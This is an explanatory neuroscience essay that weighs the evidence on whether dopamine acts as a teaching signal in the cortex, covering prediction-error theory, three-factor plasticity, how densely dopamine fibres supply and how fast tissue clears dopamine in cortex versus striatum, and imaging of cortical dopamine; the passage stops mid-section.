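# Does dopamine directly teach the cortex?

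## What would it mean for dopamine to teach the cortex?

Dopamine is a chemical messenger made by a small population of neurons deep in the brain, which release it through long, branching fibres onto much larger populations elsewhere. Neuroscientists have tied it to movement, motivation and addiction and, since the 1990s, to learning from outcomes that are better or worse than expected. Most of the evidence for its role in this learning comes from the striatum, one of the regions the fibres reach. Other fibres run to the neocortex, which humans rely on for language and planning, and neuroscientists disagree about whether dopamine plays the same role in learning there.

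### The parts involved

The neocortex (from here on, the cortex) is the layered outer sheet of the mammalian forebrain. Its areas serve perception, movement, planning and, in humans, language. The basal ganglia, which lie beneath it, are a group of linked structures that help select actions and, on many accounts, thoughts. Their main input station is the striatum. Neurons across most of the cortex send fibres to the striatum and form connections, called synapses, with its principal cells, the spiny projection neurons. The basal ganglia send output to the thalamus, a relay in the middle of the brain, which sends fibres back to the cortex.

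The relevant dopamine neurons are in two neighbouring midbrain regions, the substantia nigra and the ventral tegmental area (VTA). Fibres from the substantia nigra go mostly to the upper part of the striatum, while many from the VTA go to the nucleus accumbens, in the lower part. The VTA also supplies much of the mesocortical projection, the far sparser set of dopamine fibres that runs to the cortex.

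A reward could change the cortex by two routes. In the direct route, midbrain fibres could release dopamine in the cortex and change synapses there. In the indirect route, dopamine could change synapses in the striatum, and the altered output of the basal ganglia would then reach the cortex through the thalamus. Here, a teaching signal means one whose sign and size determine how connections change, so that later behaviour improves. In this narrow sense, dopamine teaches the cortex only through the direct route.

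### The reward prediction error

Animals learn more from surprise than from reward itself. In the late 1960s, the psychologist Leon Kamin trained rats until one cue fully predicted an outcome, then presented a new cue alongside the old one. The rats learned almost nothing about the new cue, although the outcome followed it every time. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) treats this effect, called blocking, as the result that put prediction error at the centre of learning theory.

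In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto built the idea into an algorithm, temporal difference learning. As Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, sets it out, the central quantity is

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward received now, V(now) is the reward the learner expected from its present situation onwards, and V(next) is the reward it expects from the next situation onwards. The factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight; 1 − γ can be interpreted as the chance at each step that the episode ends before the reward comes. δ is the reward prediction error. After each step, the learner multiplies δ by a fraction, the learning rate, and adds the result to V(now).

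In a simple example, a tone always comes before a drop of juice worth 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. Nothing of value follows the juice, so V(next) is 0 when the juice arrives. On the first trial the tone has no value yet, so δ is 1 and V(tone) rises from 0 to 0.1. On the second trial δ is 0.9 and V(tone) rises to 0.19. Each trial closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so after n trials V(tone) is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is about 0.65 after ten trials and 0.99 after forty-four. If the juice is omitted on the eleventh trial, the reward is 0 but the expectation was 0.65, so δ is about −0.65 and V(tone) falls to 0.59.

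The tone also produces an error. The animal cannot predict the tone, so its expectation is about 0 just beforehand and rises to 0.65 when the tone arrives. With γ close to 1, this is a positive error of about 0.65, whereas the tone produced no error on the first trial. Over training, the error shrinks at the juice and grows at the tone.

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague matched this pattern to recordings from the midbrain of macaques. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons behaved as the equation requires. They fired more when a reward, or a cue that predicted one, came unexpectedly, did not change their firing when a fully expected reward arrived, and fired less when an expected reward failed to come. The other 20 to 45% responded differently, which matters when considering which neurons project where.

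This match is a correlation, and the causal evidence came later. In a blocking experiment, δ is near zero when the outcome arrives, so a pulse of dopamine at that moment should restore learning about the new cue. Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested this in rats in 2013 by using light to activate genetically modified dopamine neurons (optogenetics), and the rats learned about the blocked cue. Others found that briefly silencing the neurons mimics a negative error. Mice will also press a lever when the only reward is light-driven dopamine activity. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, a 2023 review, describes some that kept pressing when it also brought a foot shock.

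Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes (2025), in *Dopamine and learning*, discuss a new experiment that tested whether stimulation undoes blocking by acting as a prediction error or by making the reward seem better. The results favored prediction error. The timing of the dopamine response also supports this explanation. In the mouse experiments of *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value*, learning depended on the dopamine response to the outcome and not on the earlier response to the stimulus, which tracked predicted value.

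### From an error to a changed synapse

The error is a single number, but the striatum has an enormous number of synapses, and nearly all of them had nothing to do with the reward. Finding the ones that did is called the credit assignment problem. Dopamine's anatomy makes this harder, because one dopamine neuron can spread its fibres over as much as 5% of the striatum (Reynolds, Avvisati and colleagues, 2022, *Coincidence of cholinergic pauses, dopaminergic activation and depolarisation of spiny projection neurons*). The dopamine it releases then diffuses to nearby synapses.

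The usual answer is a three-factor rule. A synapse changes only if activity in the sending neuron, activity in the receiving neuron and a further signal such as dopamine combine:

change in strength = rate × δ × eligibility trace

The eligibility trace is a short-lived mark that joint activity leaves at a synapse. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a δ of 0.65, a synapse with a trace of 0.5 strengthens by 0.0325. A neighbouring synapse that was silent has a trace of 0 and doesn't change, however much dopamine reaches it. If δ is −0.65, the first synapse weakens by 0.0325. The trace also links a reward to the activity that earned it, which usually happened well before the reward arrived.

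Fisher, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement determines the timing dependence of corticostriatal synaptic plasticity in vivo*, looked for such a trace in anaesthetised rats. They stimulated the motor cortex, made a single striatal neuron fire within milliseconds of the input, and repeated the pairing sixty times, once every ten seconds. The pairing alone slightly weakened the connection when the cortical input came before the spike, and did not change it significantly when the input came after. They then added a flash of light one second after each pairing and, a second after that, a burst of electrical stimulation to the substantia nigra, which rats find rewarding, so that the flash signalled reward. With these additions, input before the spike produced a lasting strengthening, and input after the spike produced a lasting weakening. Drugs that blocked one type of dopamine receptor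 together with a receptor for adenosine, another messenger, abolished the strengthening.

Without the flash, the rewarding stimulation came two seconds after the pairing and strengthened nothing. Fisher and colleagues infer that the trace has gone by then. They may be right, but the comparison is based on five neurons, and the flash also seems to have excited the striatal cells through the thalamus, as well as bringing the signal forward by a second. The safer conclusion is that a reinforcing event one second after the pairing works and that the window is short.

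Reynolds and colleagues activated dopamine neurons and excited the receiving cell during a pause in the striatum's cholinergic interneurons, a rare cell type (about 1% of cells there) that releases acetylcholine. Twenty minutes later, the cell's response to cortical input was 17.2% higher. Dopamine during the pause without excitation of the cell lowered the response by 14.0%, and excitation without dopamine lowered it by 15.8%. When they combined dopamine and excitation while the interneurons were most active, the response changed little. So the rule has at least one more factor than its name suggests, the activity of these interneurons.

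These experiments are why the striatum serves as the model case. Its dopamine fibres are dense, the error signal is present, and experimenters have watched synapses from the cortex change in a living brain when reinforcement arrives at the right moment. Even here, the evidence is incomplete. In Fisher's recordings, the same reinforcement strengthened some synapses and weakened others, depending on the order of firing. A three-factor rule with a signed trace would produce that result, but so would a signal that only stabilises changes whose direction local activity has already set. A dip in dopamine would distinguish the two, because under the three-factor rule a negative δ should reverse both changes. But the recordings compare bursts of dopamine with mistimed or missing ones, and the evidence for the negative half of the rule comes mainly from behaviour.

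### A contested signal

Researchers dispute how well the equation describes dopamine neurons. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) gave untrained mice drops of sugar water at random moments, on average one every 12 seconds, and measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. The first few drops are the least expected, so under the prediction-error account the response should start high and fall slightly as the mice get used to the place. Instead, it grew in every mouse. Jeong and colleagues propose that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth finding, and that the animal then searches back through memory for what came before. In *Dopamine dynamics during stimulus-reward learning in mice can be explained by performance*, Bakhurin, Hughes and colleagues (2025) put force sensors on head-fixed mice and found that small pushes and licks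 fully accounted for the VTA activity that others interpret as prediction error. Manipulating the neurons changed how the mice moved but not how they learned. In *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information*, Kahnt and Schoenbaum (2025) keep the idea of a prediction error but extend it beyond value. They review experiments in rats and humans which suggest that brief dopamine changes also carry information about features of a reward that make it neither better nor worse.

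Defenders of the standard account have replied. *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025) reports that unsignaled extra rewards weakened a cue's effect on licking and dopamine, but extra rewards signaled by another cue did not. Temporal difference learning can produce that pattern if it represents the time between trials suitably, while the backward-looking model apparently cannot. Proponents of the backward-looking model answer, in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, that mice may treat the two cues as one, which would keep the original cue's effect from weakening. Naoshige Uchida's group at Harvard has traced a circuit that seems to perform the subtraction in temporal difference learning. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, describes how activating one class of striatal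 neuron triggers a burst in dopamine neurons and then a delayed inhibition, which subtracts the recent past from the present, much as the algorithm subtracts V(now) from V(next).

Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, found that mice with ten minutes between trials learned a cue in about 9 pairings, while mice with one minute between trials needed about 94. Both groups therefore took about the same total time to learn. The equation doesn't predict this, because its learning rate is a number the modeller picks.

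Bakhurin's conclusion is the hardest to accept in full, because it fits poorly with the unblocking result and with the finding that mice learn to press levers for dopamine. The challenge to the idea that dopamine signals value looks stronger. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded striatal dopamine in rats learning, without reward, which neutral cue followed which. Dopamine tracked errors in the rats' predictions about the cues. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020), cues paired with artificial dopamine pulses did not become valuable in themselves, but rats associated them with whatever came next. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*,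 argue that at the tail of the striatum the error concerns the animal's own actions. If these groups are right, dopamine could teach a brain region without teaching it anything about reward.

### One kind of learning per region, or a mixture?

If the striatum has both the error and synapses that can use it, it seems natural to assign reinforcement learning to the striatum and other kinds of learning to other regions. Kenji Doya proposed such a division in 1999. As *A computational model of representation learning in the brain cortex* (Granato, Cartoni and colleagues, 2021) summarises it, the cortex learns without supervision, the basal ganglia learn by reinforcement, and the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that tunes movement, learns under supervision. The three kinds differ in the feedback they need. Unsupervised learning needs none and picks up regularities, such as which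 edges tend to occur together in images. Reinforcement learning uses a single grade, like δ, which doesn't indicate what would have been better. Supervised learning needs the right answer, or the error in each output, on every attempt.

If Doya's division is right, dopamine in the cortex does something other than teach. Granato and colleagues belong to a group that defends a rival view, published in 2019, that the cortex, basal ganglia and cerebellum each mix several kinds of learning. They point out that dopamine fibres reach prefrontal, motor and higher sensory areas, and in their simulation a mix of unsupervised and reinforcement learning did best. The simulation shows that a cortex could benefit from a reward signal, but not that a real cortex receives one in usable form. The presence of fibres doesn't settle that either, because dopamine can affect a neuron in several ways.

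### Four possible roles, and how to tell them apart

When dopamine reaches a patch of cortex during learning, it might be teaching. If so, it acts as δ in the three-factor rule. Bursts and dips in dopamine change the strength of recently active synapses in opposite directions, and bigger errors cause bigger changes.

It might only permit plasticity. Activity within the cortex would then decide which synapses grow stronger and which weaker, and dopamine would set how much they change:

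change in strength = gain × local change

The gain depends on dopamine and never falls below zero, while the local change can have either sign. Removing dopamine stops learning and adding more speeds it up, but no amount reverses its direction. Dopamine may work this way even in the best-studied pathway. Coddington (2023) reports that well-calibrated manipulations of dopamine in mice had effects inconsistent with value learning, and that a neural network predicted these effects when dopamine set its learning rate instead of serving as an error signal.

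Dopamine might instead alter ongoing activity, making cortical cells more or less excitable for as long as it is present. This effect is easy to mistake for teaching. If a drug blocks dopamine in an animal's cortex, the animal may see, remember or move less well while the drug lasts, and so look like a poor learner. Researchers can check by training the animal with the drug and testing it without. If it performs normally at once, it learned despite the drug. Experiments that stimulate dopamine release are ambiguous in the same way. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* that dopamine pulses directly prompt the learned response as well as helping to form it.

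Finally, cortical dopamine might have no part in learning at all, so that an animal without it learns just as fast and just as much. The other roles can overlap, since one pulse may excite a cell now and change its synapses for later, which is part of why the literature is hard to read. To claim that dopamine directly teaches some area of the cortex, one would want evidence on five points:

1. Dopamine fibres arrive there, close enough to the synapses that change.
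2. They carry errors about outcomes. A fibre that is equally active for every drop of juice, expected or not, reports reward but no error.
3. The dopamine acts in time. It has to rise before the eligibility trace fades, and clear before the next outcome, or the credit for one event spills over onto another. The striatal figure of a second or two need not hold in the cortex, where traces could last longer.
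4. Synapses change in the right direction, with opposite changes for outcomes better and worse than expected.
5. Dopamine in that area is both needed and sufficient. Blocking it there impairs learning, and supplying it there, at the right moment and without a natural reward, produces learning.

The last point concerns dopamine in the cortex specifically, which most of the famous causal experiments don't isolate. They stimulate or silence cell bodies in the midbrain, which changes dopamine in the striatum and the cortex together, and a drug in the bloodstream is no more selective. If the cortex then changes, the cause may lie in the striatum, which can affect the cortex through the thalamus. Uchida's group came closer to the local manipulation needed to test the cortex when it shone light on dopamine fibres within the nucleus accumbens instead of giving mice water. Even that is not perfectly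 local, because an impulse that starts in a fibre can travel back to the cell body and out along other branches.

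## How much dopamine reaches the cortex, and how fast does it act there?

Dopamine fibres are dense in the striatum but sparse in most of the cortex, and the cortex removes dopamine more slowly than the striatum does. Both differences are reasons to doubt that dopamine could teach the cortex directly.

### The contrast with the striatum

A rat's forebrain gets its dopamine from only about 15,000 to 20,000 cells on each side of the brain, according to Seamans (2007) in *Dopamine anatomy*. Their fibres release dopamine from small swellings called varicosities, so counting these is a reasonable way to compare regions. Seamans cites a 1987 count by Descarries and colleagues of 1,315,000 varicosities per cubic millimetre in layer V of the rat's medial prefrontal cortex (mPFC), the part of its frontal cortex nearest the midline.

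A cubic millimetre contains a billion cubic micrometres, so each varicosity has about 760 cubic micrometres to itself, the volume of a sphere with a radius of 5.7 micrometres. Moss and Bolam (2008), in *A Dopaminergic Axon Lattice in the Striatum*, estimated the corresponding radius for the rat striatum. They measured how often a dopamine synapse lay close to a synapse from the cortex or thalamus in electron microscope images, then extrapolated from their thin slices to three dimensions. They concluded that everything in the striatum lies within about 1 micrometre of a dopamine synapse. A sphere of that radius holds 4.2 cubic micrometres, which would make release sites about 180 times denser in the striatum than in layer V of the mPFC.

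A small error in the radius would change this ratio a lot, because volume grows with the cube of the radius. If the true striatal radius were 1.3 micrometres, the ratio would be about 83. But layer V of the mPFC is one of the better-supplied parts of the rat cortex, so the gap is wider elsewhere.

Chemical measurements also point to a large difference: Zhou (2025), in *Whole-Brain Confocal Imaging Provides an Accurate Global View*, puts the dopamine content of the striatum at about 70 times that of the frontal cortex in both rodents and humans. Zhou also stained a slice of mouse brain for an enzyme that dopamine neurons need and photographed the whole slice at one setting. The striatum was intensely bright and the cortex barely visible. Researchers who study the cortex usually adjust the microscope until the cortical fibres show up well, and at those settings the striatum would be overexposed.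 Their pictures accurately show where the cortical fibres run, but they can lead readers to overestimate how many there are.

### Where in the cortex the fibres go

Dopamine fibres are spread unevenly across the cortex. Seamans reports that in mammals, primary sensory areas such as the primary visual cortex get few, while the motor, prefrontal and anterior cingulate areas get the most. (The anterior cingulate is on the inner surface of each hemisphere, towards the front.) The pattern is similar in birds, although their forebrains mostly lack the layers of a mammalian cortex. In *The Dopaminergic Innervation of the Avian Telencephalon*, Durstewitz, Kröner and Güntürkün (1999) found that primary sensory regions in birds have almost no dopamine fibres, and that the density rises gradually towards regions that combine the senses or control movement. If dopamine teaches any part of the cortex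 directly, it is least likely to do so in the areas that handle the first stages of vision, hearing and touch.

Berger, Verney and colleagues (1985), in *New dopaminergic terminal fields in the motor, visual (area 18b) and retrosplenial*, reported dopamine terminals in three more areas of the rat cortex, including a visual area outside the primary visual cortex. Awenowicz (1999), in *The Role of Dopamine in Normal Rodent Motor Cortex*, described the motor cortex of rodents and primates as densely supplied with dopamine, though neuroscientists had previously thought the supply sparse. The supply is dense only by the standards of the cortex, since the motor cortex in Zhou's slice was also faint beside the striatum.

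Neighbouring cortical areas can differ considerably in how densely dopamine fibres supply them. In mice, a dense band of dopamine fibres runs through the deep layers of the mPFC, but *Dopamine Development in the Mouse Orbital Prefrontal Cortex Is Protracted* describes only scattered fibres in the orbital prefrontal cortex, and practically none at its front end.

Dopamine fibres spread more widely through the cortex in primates than in rodents. In humans, dopamine-like fibres reach every cortical area that anatomists have sampled, including visual and touch areas. They are densest in the motor areas, the anterior cingulate and the insula, which is folded into the side of the brain. In the rat's prefrontal cortex, the deep layers (V and VI) get the strongest supply, whereas in primates the upper layers (I to III) get at least as much as the deep ones. Seamans draws here on a 1991 review by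 Berger, Gaspar and Verney, who described the differences between rodents and primates as "unexpected" in their title.

These differences in dopamine supply matter because most of the experiments use rodents. If dopamine did nothing in some sensory area of the mouse, the corresponding human area might still respond, because it has more dopamine fibres. A strong effect in the rodent mPFC doesn't show that the rest of the cortex works the same way, because the mPFC has an unusually rich dopamine supply.

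### A stain that marks two messengers

Many of these maps, including Zhou's, rely on a stain for tyrosine hydroxylase (TH), the enzyme that starts the production of dopamine. Neurons that make noradrenaline also need TH, because they first make dopamine and then convert it into noradrenaline with a second enzyme, dopamine beta-hydroxylase (DBH). As Durstewitz and colleagues explain, a cell with TH makes dopamine if it lacks DBH and noradrenaline if it has it. A stain for TH alone can't distinguish the two types of cell.

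Noradrenaline fibres hardly affect TH staining in the striatum, where they are rare, but they are common in the cortex, and no simple correction works there. Between 10 and 50% of the noradrenaline fibres in human cortex pick up the TH stain, and these fibres are most numerous in the primary motor and sensory areas, so TH maps probably overstate the dopamine supply most in those areas. If anything, this strengthens Zhou's point, since some of the faint cortical signal in the photograph must have come from noradrenaline fibres.

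Researchers can stain for both enzymes and subtract one result from the other, or use an antibody that binds dopamine itself. *Light and electron microscopic characterization of dopamine‐immunoreactive axons* used such an antibody in human temporal cortex and found dopamine fibres through the whole depth of the cortex, with more in layers I–II and V–VIa than in between. Noradrenaline fibres alone therefore don't explain the two bands that TH stains show in this area. Staining for the dopamine transporter, the protein through which dopamine fibres take dopamine back up, misses many cortical fibres because they carry so little of it.

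### Does sparse mean unimportant?

Some experiments have found that dopamine excites pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, while others have found that it inhibits them. Zhou suggests that the effects may be too small to detect reliably.

That is possible, but the way dopamine receptors work could also explain the conflicting results. The receptors fall into two families, D1 and D2, which have opposite effects on cyclic AMP, a messenger inside the cell. Seamans notes that in the rodent prefrontal cortex, both families occur on pyramidal cells and on other neurons. Both set off slow chemical reactions that change how the cell responds to its other inputs, and neither usually produces a large electrical current of its own. Dopamine could therefore make one cell fire more and another fire less, or affect the same cell differently depending on its other inputs. Conflicting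 results are about what we would expect in that case, even if dopamine's effects were large.

The contacts between fibres and cells are also more widespread than the density suggests. In *Catecholaminergic Innervation of Pyramidal Neurons in the Human Temporal Cortex*, Benavides-Piccione, Arellano and DeFelipe (2005) used healthy-looking tissue that surgeons had removed from epilepsy patients. They injected dye into 71 pyramidal cells in several layers, stained the surrounding fibres for TH, and traced every contact. All 71 cells had contacts, 1,503 in total, with an average of about 19 to 26 per cell depending on the layer. The true figures must be higher because the method loses part of each cell. Krimer, Jakab and Goldman-Rakic (1997) had earlier found 90 contacts per pyramidal cell in layer III of the macaque prefrontal cortex. They checked four of these with an electron microscope and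 confirmed that the membranes touched in all four.

Both counts use TH, so some of the contacts belong to noradrenaline fibres. A bigger problem for the idea that dopamine acts as a teacher is that learning changes synapses, and a cell with some dopamine contacts may have thousands of synapses that are nowhere near one. Benavides-Piccione and colleagues report 0.35 to 0.66 contacts per 100 micrometres of dendrite (the branches on which a neuron receives input) in human temporal cortex, or one every 150 to 290 micrometres. In macaque prefrontal cortex they report 0.75 to 1.65, or one every 60 to 130 micrometres. About a quarter of the human contacts also sat in small clusters, which leaves longer gaps elsewhere. Dopamine therefore has to reach most synapses from some distance away.

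Dopamine receptors are more widespread than dopamine fibres. *Comparative distributions of dopamine D-1 and D-2 receptors in the cerebral cortex* reports D1 receptors in every cortical region and layer examined in rats, cats and monkeys, including the primary visual and touch areas, with higher densities in cats and monkeys than in rats. The presence of receptors in places with few fibres suggests that some dopamine reaches those places, although the receptors could also be inactive most of the time.

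Another problem with the ratio of 70 to 1 is that it mostly reflects dopamine stored inside the fibres, while receptors respond only to dopamine outside them. The concentration outside depends on how fast the fibres release dopamine and how fast the tissue removes it. Morón, Brockington and colleagues (2002), in *Dopamine Uptake through the Norepinephrine Transporter in Brain Regions with Low Levels*, measured uptake in mouse tissue and found it 7.6 times slower in the frontal cortex than in the striatum. If release in the cortex is 70 times lower, in line with the stores, the steady concentration there would be lower by a factor of 70/7.6, or about 9. This is a rough estimate, because release may not be proportional to stores and uptake isn't the only way to remove dopamine. Still, a sensitive receptor could make up for a ninefold difference much more easily than a seventyfold one.

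### How the cortex clears dopamine

In the striatum, transporters on the dopamine fibres quickly pull dopamine back in after a varicosity releases it. They account for about 95% of uptake there, according to Seamans. The number of these transporters in a region can shape its dopamine signal more than the pattern of release does. *Computational modelling identifies key determinants of subregion-specific dopamine dynamics in the striatum* simulated tens of thousands of release sites and attributed the differences between the upper and lower striatum mainly to their transporters.

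In the prefrontal cortex the process goes differently:

1. A varicosity releases dopamine, and few transporters are close enough to catch it. Sesack, Hawrylak and colleagues (1998), in *Dopamine axon varicosities in the prelimbic division of the rat prefrontal cortex*, found that the dopamine fibres of this area, which is part of the mPFC, carry few dopamine transporters. The ones they do carry are almost all on the stretches between varicosities, away from the release sites.
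2. The dopamine diffuses outwards. Some of it meets a dopamine transporter further along a fibre. Seamans puts the share of uptake through these at about 40%.
3. Much of the rest reaches noradrenaline fibres and enters them through the noradrenaline transporter, which binds dopamine more tightly than the dopamine transporter does.
4. Enzymes break down what remains, mainly one called catechol-O-methyltransferase (COMT) and, to a lesser degree, monoamine oxidase.

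Morón and colleagues tested the third step with genetically modified mice. They ground up brain tissue so that the nerve endings broke off and resealed, gave these endings radioactive dopamine for four minutes, and measured how much they took up. Endings from the frontal cortex took up 0.45 picomoles per minute per milligram of protein, compared with 3.44 for those from the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum. In mice without the dopamine transporter, uptake fell by 76% in the caudate but stayed normal in the frontal cortex. In mice without the noradrenaline transporter, uptake in the frontal cortex fell by 55%.

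So the noradrenaline transporter clears most of the dopamine in the frontal cortex of mice, at least in this preparation. Results from living rats agree only in part. Cass and Gerhardt (1995), in *In vivo assessment of dopamine uptake in rat medial prefrontal cortex*, injected tiny amounts of dopamine into the mPFC and measured its clearance with and without drugs that block each transporter. At 2.5 to 5 millimetres below the brain's surface, the dopamine transporter cleared most of it. The noradrenaline transporter played a larger role closer to the surface.

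These studies used different species and methods, and dopamine puffed from a pipette may not behave like dopamine released from a fibre. Morón's samples came from the whole front tip of the brain, which mixes several areas. Transporter levels do vary between areas. Sesack and colleagues saw dense staining in the upper layers of the dorsal anterior cingulate, close to the area where they found so little. In humans, Ciliax, Drash and colleagues detected the transporter in motor, premotor, cingulate and prefrontal cortex (*Immunocytochemical localization of the dopamine transporter in human brain*). Slow clearance is therefore a fair generalisation about the prefrontal areas where people have measured it, but a guess about many other cortical areas.

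The effect of slower clearance is easier to see if we separate the time dopamine takes to reach a synapse from the time it stays there. In free solution at body temperature, a dopamine molecule takes about 7 milliseconds on average to move 5.7 micrometres, the radius of each varicosity's share of the tissue in layer V of the rat mPFC. Even if crowded tissue slows it threefold, the trip takes about 20 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with a learning window of around a second.

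The dopamine signal is slow in the cortex because dopamine stays there longer. Suppose, for illustration, that uptake in the striatum halves the dopamine outside the fibres every 0.1 seconds. With uptake 7.6 times slower in the cortex, halving would take 0.76 seconds there. One second after a burst, 0.1% of the extra dopamine would remain in the striatum and 40% in the cortex. Dopamine also spreads further in the cortex before it is removed. Diffusion distance grows with the square root of time, so a lifetime 7.6 times longer means about 2.8 times the distance and roughly 21 times the volume. The same amount of dopamine is then much more dilute, so its effect depends on how tightly the receptors bind it. Spühler and Hauri (2013) simulated this relation in *Decoding the Dopamine Signal in Macaque Prefrontal Cortex*, comparing the concentration at various distances from a release site with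 the affinity of the receptors.

### Dopamine from noradrenaline fibres

Noradrenaline fibres may also supply some of the cortex's dopamine. *Release of dopamine*, a page on the ADHD information site ADxS, asserts that noradrenaline neurons can release dopamine, especially in the prefrontal cortex. The page is a weak source for such an important claim, but the claim is chemically plausible. Every noradrenaline neuron makes dopamine as a precursor to noradrenaline, and its transporters take up more from outside the cell. If the enzyme DBH doesn't convert all of this dopamine in time, the neuron could release some of it along with the noradrenaline.

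Dopamine release from noradrenaline fibres would help explain why dopamine receptors are common in areas with few dopamine fibres. It would also complicate most of the evidence about cortical learning. A sensor that detects dopamine in the cortex can't show which kind of fibre released it, so a rise during learning might not come from the midbrain neurons that signal prediction errors. Silencing those neurons would leave part of the cortex's dopamine supply in place. The chemical comparison with the striatum would also need adjusting, because the dopamine in a sample of frontal cortex includes any dopamine in the noradrenaline fibres.

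The two systems could interact without such release. Noradrenaline and dopamine compete for the noradrenaline transporter, so a burst of noradrenaline might keep dopamine around for longer. A drug that blocks this transporter raises the levels of both in the frontal cortex, so if an animal learns better on the drug, it is hard to tell which was responsible.

### Can so blurred a signal mark the right synapses?

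The spread of dopamine in space is the smaller problem, because eligibility traces could mark the right synapses, as they are thought to do in the striatum. Dopamine has to reach a high enough concentration at the marked synapses, but it doesn't have to be delivered to each one separately.

Some researchers doubt that the signal is so diffuse. *Synapse-like specializations at dopamine release sites orchestrate efficient and precise neuromodulatory signaling* argues that release is precise. In its cultures of cortical and striatal neurons, dopamine receptors formed small clusters about 2 micrometres apart. A chapter from the American College of Neuropsychopharmacology (ACNP, 2000) says that dopamine may travel further in the prelimbic cortex, but is unlikely to act diffusely, like a hormone, because its receptors sit in specific places.

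This inference is too quick, because a receptor's position shows where dopamine acts but is weak evidence of how far the dopamine has travelled. Seamans describes a study of human and monkey cortex in which none of 21 synapses formed by TH-stained fibres had D1 receptors. The receptors usually lay beside large excitatory synapses of a different kind, so they do have specific locations, but not opposite the release sites. About 93% of varicosities form synapses in one part of the rat's prefrontal cortex, compared with only about 39% in one part of the monkey's. The primate cortex, which has the wider dopamine supply, may therefore also depend more on diffusion.

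Blurring in time is a more serious problem. In the illustrative figures used earlier, dopamine has a half-life of 0.76 seconds in the cortex. Suppose an animal's action turns out better than expected, and one second later the animal takes another action whose outcome is exactly as expected. The second action deserves no credit, but 40% of the extra dopamine from the first outcome is still there, and it strengthens the synapses that the second action has just marked. For the leftover to fall below 5%, the animal would have to wait about 3.3 seconds between outcomes, compared with about 0.4 seconds in the striatum.

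Slow removal also weakens the signal for a disappointment. When dopamine neurons pause, the concentration falls only as fast as the tissue clears the dopamine already released. With the same figures, a half-second pause would cut dopamine by 97% in the striatum but by only 37% in the cortex. A receptor that needs a deep dip would not respond to the change in the cortex. A synapse that added up the shortfall over several seconds might still respond, because the shallower dip takes longer to refill and the total shortfall, relative to the normal level, is the same.

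These numbers depend on a half-life chosen for illustration, and areas with more transporters would clear dopamine faster. They suggest that dopamine in the prefrontal cortex could plausibly provide separate feedback on outcomes that arrive several seconds apart, if the eligibility traces there last long enough. It would be poorly suited to providing feedback on each step in a rapid sequence of movements or thoughts.

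## What do dopamine signals in the cortex report?

Dopamine in the rodent cortex rises with rewards, but also with shocks, puffs of air, predictive cues and the animal's own movements. To teach the value of outcomes as the prediction-error account describes, the signal would have to rise for good outcomes and fall for bad ones, shift from the reward to the cue during learning, and dip when an expected reward doesn't come. There is some evidence that it shifts, but little that it falls for bad outcomes or dips when a reward is omitted, although current methods could easily miss a dip.

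### Two ways to watch dopamine

Researchers can use calcium imaging to record activity in dopamine fibres in the cortex. Calcium flows into a nerve fibre whenever an impulse passes along it. Researchers use a virus to make dopamine neurons produce a protein that glows more brightly when it binds calcium, and then record the glow from their fibres. A two-photon microscope can resolve single fibres. Fibre photometry, a simpler technique, collects the light from a whole patch of tissue through an implanted optical fibre. Both techniques show when fibres are active, but not how much dopamine they release or how far it spreads. Both also miss any dopamine that noradrenaline fibres release, because those fibres don't contain the glowing protein.

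The other method detects dopamine itself. As *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* explains, sensors such as dLight and GRAB-DA consist of a dopamine receptor joined to a fluorescent protein, which lights up when dopamine binds. These sensors don't identify the source of the dopamine, and they might also respond to noradrenaline. When measured with photometry, their signal is an average over hundreds of micrometres. The signal also fades slowly. In a dish, one recent sensor takes about 54 milliseconds to respond to dopamine and about 570 milliseconds to recover.

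Bouchard, Boutin and colleagues (2026), in *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals*, tested how much noradrenaline neurons contribute to the sensor's signal in the mPFC. When they silenced these neurons with light while mice received water or a puff of air, the signal fell only slightly. In a separate test, a single 10-millisecond pulse of light to midbrain dopamine neurons produced a clear response in the mPFC. So most of what the sensor detects there seems to be dopamine from the midbrain, at least when mice receive water or air puffs.

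### Shocks and rewards in the prefrontal cortex

The mPFC is hard to image because it lies on the inner wall of the hemisphere. In *Functional diversity of dopamine axons in prefrontal cortex during classical conditioning*, Abe, Kambe and colleagues (2024) slid a small glass prism between a mouse's hemispheres to bend the microscope's light onto that wall. They gave thirsty mice drops of water at random times and, about once for every seven drops, a mild electric shock to the tail. Of 162 dopamine fibres, 75 responded more strongly to the shock and 25 more strongly to the water. Many fibres responded to both. The shocks also made the mice run, but running doesn't explain the response to the shock, because the fibres' activity didn't increase significantly when the mice started running on their own.

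Shocks and unexpected water both increased activity here, which is a problem for the idea that the signal teaches value. In the three-factor rule, a shock should produce a negative δ and unexpected water a positive one. The difference in sign could be preserved if the two groups of fibres supplied different synapses. However, Abe and colleagues found no anatomical separation between the groups, and dopamine spreads before the tissue removes it, so many synapses would receive a mixture of the two signals.

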